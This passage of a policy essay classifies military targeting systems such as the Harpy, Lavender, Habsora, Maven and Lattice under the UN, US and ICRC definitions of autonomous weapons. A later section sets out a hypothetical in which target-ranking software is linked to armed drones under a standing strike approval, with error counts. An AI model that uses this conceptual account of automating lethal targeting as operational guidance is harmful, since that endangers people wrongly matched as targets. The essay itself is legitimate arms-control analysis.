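Under the identification reading, the missile is the only system that does not select targets. It recognises a radar signal, but it is confirming an object that its crew has already singled out. Under a very loose version of this reading, in which any recognition is selection, the missile and every other homing weapon would select targets.

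Several of the other classifications would change under a stricter definition of selection that also requires the machine to put the object forward for attack. Maven and Lattice would then select targets only when a unit uses them to propose targets, not when they label objects on a map. Habsora would not count if it only checked addresses, and Lavender would not count if the Israeli military's account of it is correct. The Harpy and the air-defence battery would still count, since they match objects only to attack them.

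The Harpy is the only system in the table that selects targets under the final-choice reading, because no person decides to attack the particular radar it hits. Its users do decide to launch it against every radar in the library, but if that counted as the final choice, no machine could ever make one, and the reading could not distinguish the Harpy from a missile whose crew had picked the target.

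The narrowing column is the least informative because almost every system gets "in part", even though the systems vary enormously in how much they narrow the candidates. Lavender reportedly reduced a whole population to a list, while the air-defence battery may begin with six objects in the sky. The Harpy rules out whatever doesn't match its library after people have chosen the area and the kind of target. The homing missile gets a "no" because people had narrowed the candidates to one before it left the aircraft.

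In the three columns on autonomous weapons, the Harpy differs from the other systems because it strikes a radar that nobody has individually chosen. It meets the ICRC's description because its users don't know the specific target, and the Pentagon's because a type of emitter in an area is not a specific target group. Its users set only the characteristics of possible targets, which doesn't exclude it under paragraph 25. The UN text also covers it if it can kill radar crews, even though its purpose is to destroy the radars.

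South Africa suggested on 31 August that the text should require a system to "positively identify" its target. The adopted paragraph leaves out "positively", which seems wise. A state could have used the word to argue that the text doesn't cover a weapon with an unreliable classifier, because such a weapon never positively identifies anything, and that argument would have been strongest for the least reliable weapons.

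The US column lists the battery and the homing missile as "no, semi-autonomous" because they are weapon systems, which the directive covers, and their operators select the targets. It lists Maven, Habsora and Lavender as "no" because, as ordinary headquarters software, they would fall outside the directive's categories. If a force connected any of them to a weapon closely enough to make one system and still required a person to select each target, that system would also be semi-autonomous. Lattice will probably be the first to be connected this closely, because connecting weapons is part of what Anduril sells.

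The UN answers are unsettled because of the word "capable". A Patriot whose operators fire every missile themselves still has its automatic mode, and a Lattice installation may have a setting that lets targets pass to a weapon without review. These features favour including both systems, but the operators' choice of each target favours excluding them. Under US policy, the result depends on whether anyone intends to use the automatic mode. Under the ICRC's approach, both systems remain outside the definition for as long as a person chooses each target, so a change in how they are used could easily bring them within it.

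### Moving the same software across the line

The rocket-launcher software needs very little change to become part of an autonomous weapon. Its detector, threshold and ranking formula can stay as they are. An engineer connects the ranked list to a group of armed drones, and a commander signs a standing approval, valid until midnight, to strike any rocket launcher the software finds in a particular district. Starting from the top of the list, each drone takes the next vehicle, flies to its coordinates and hits it.

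Sari notes that a missile that only flies to preset coordinates cannot select targets, and neither can these drones. But he also notes that, under the UN wording, either the weapon or its other components may perform the critical functions. Here the server identifies and selects targets and the drone engages them, so the combined system performs all three functions.

This also weakens Sari's prediction that autonomous weapons will perform only a few selection tasks because they can't carry a headquarters' computing power. A linked drone can use that power remotely, but it needs a working connection. Sari counts connectivity among the present limits, and an enemy will try to jam it. The arrangement is therefore unreliable against a capable opponent, but much more reliable against an armed group with no jammers.

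The commander has approved only a category of targets. At the UN talks, Pakistan said the Group should worry most about almost this case, in which a munition is sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time. It asked for the record to reflect that a group defined only by target characteristics is not a specific group. The understanding the Chair recorded four days later has the same effect.

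Even if a human authorized everything in advance, the commander's order isn't a decision about any particular vehicle. France explained on the opening day that a system can still meet the definition when people set some characteristics in advance. Turkey put on record its understanding that another paragraph of the report doesn't preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has previously authorized, but this bears on whether a state may use such a system rather than whether it meets the definition.

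The standing approval also changes what the software's settings do. At the default threshold, the software matches 90 launchers and 60 other vehicles. An officer reviewing the matches may reject those 60 or never see them, but under the standing approval, drones will strike all 60 given enough drones and time. The stricter setting matches 70 launchers and 10 other vehicles, so changing this one setting spares 50 of the wrong vehicles but also 20 launchers. The developer who chose the default, and who may never have heard of the district, now has more influence over who is hit than the officer used to have.

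The three texts can differ on when the combination becomes an autonomous weapon. Suppose the engineer finishes the link on Monday, the staff decide on Wednesday to use it without individual approvals, and the commander signs the order on Friday. Under paragraph 25, the change comes on Monday, when the combination becomes capable of the whole sequence. Under US policy, it comes on Wednesday, when people begin to intend that use, and the force then needs senior approval before fielding the system. The ICRC's test of what the user knows is met by Friday at the latest, when the commander releases drones against vehicles nobody has seen, but the ICRC also says that a change of doctrine can be enough, which suggests Wednesday.

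The order lapses at midnight, and on Saturday the officer goes back to approving vehicles one at a time. The Pentagon could then treat the system as semi-autonomous again, if nobody intends to issue another such order. But the link that the engineer built on Monday is still in place, so there is still an argument under paragraph 25 for calling the combination an autonomous weapon.
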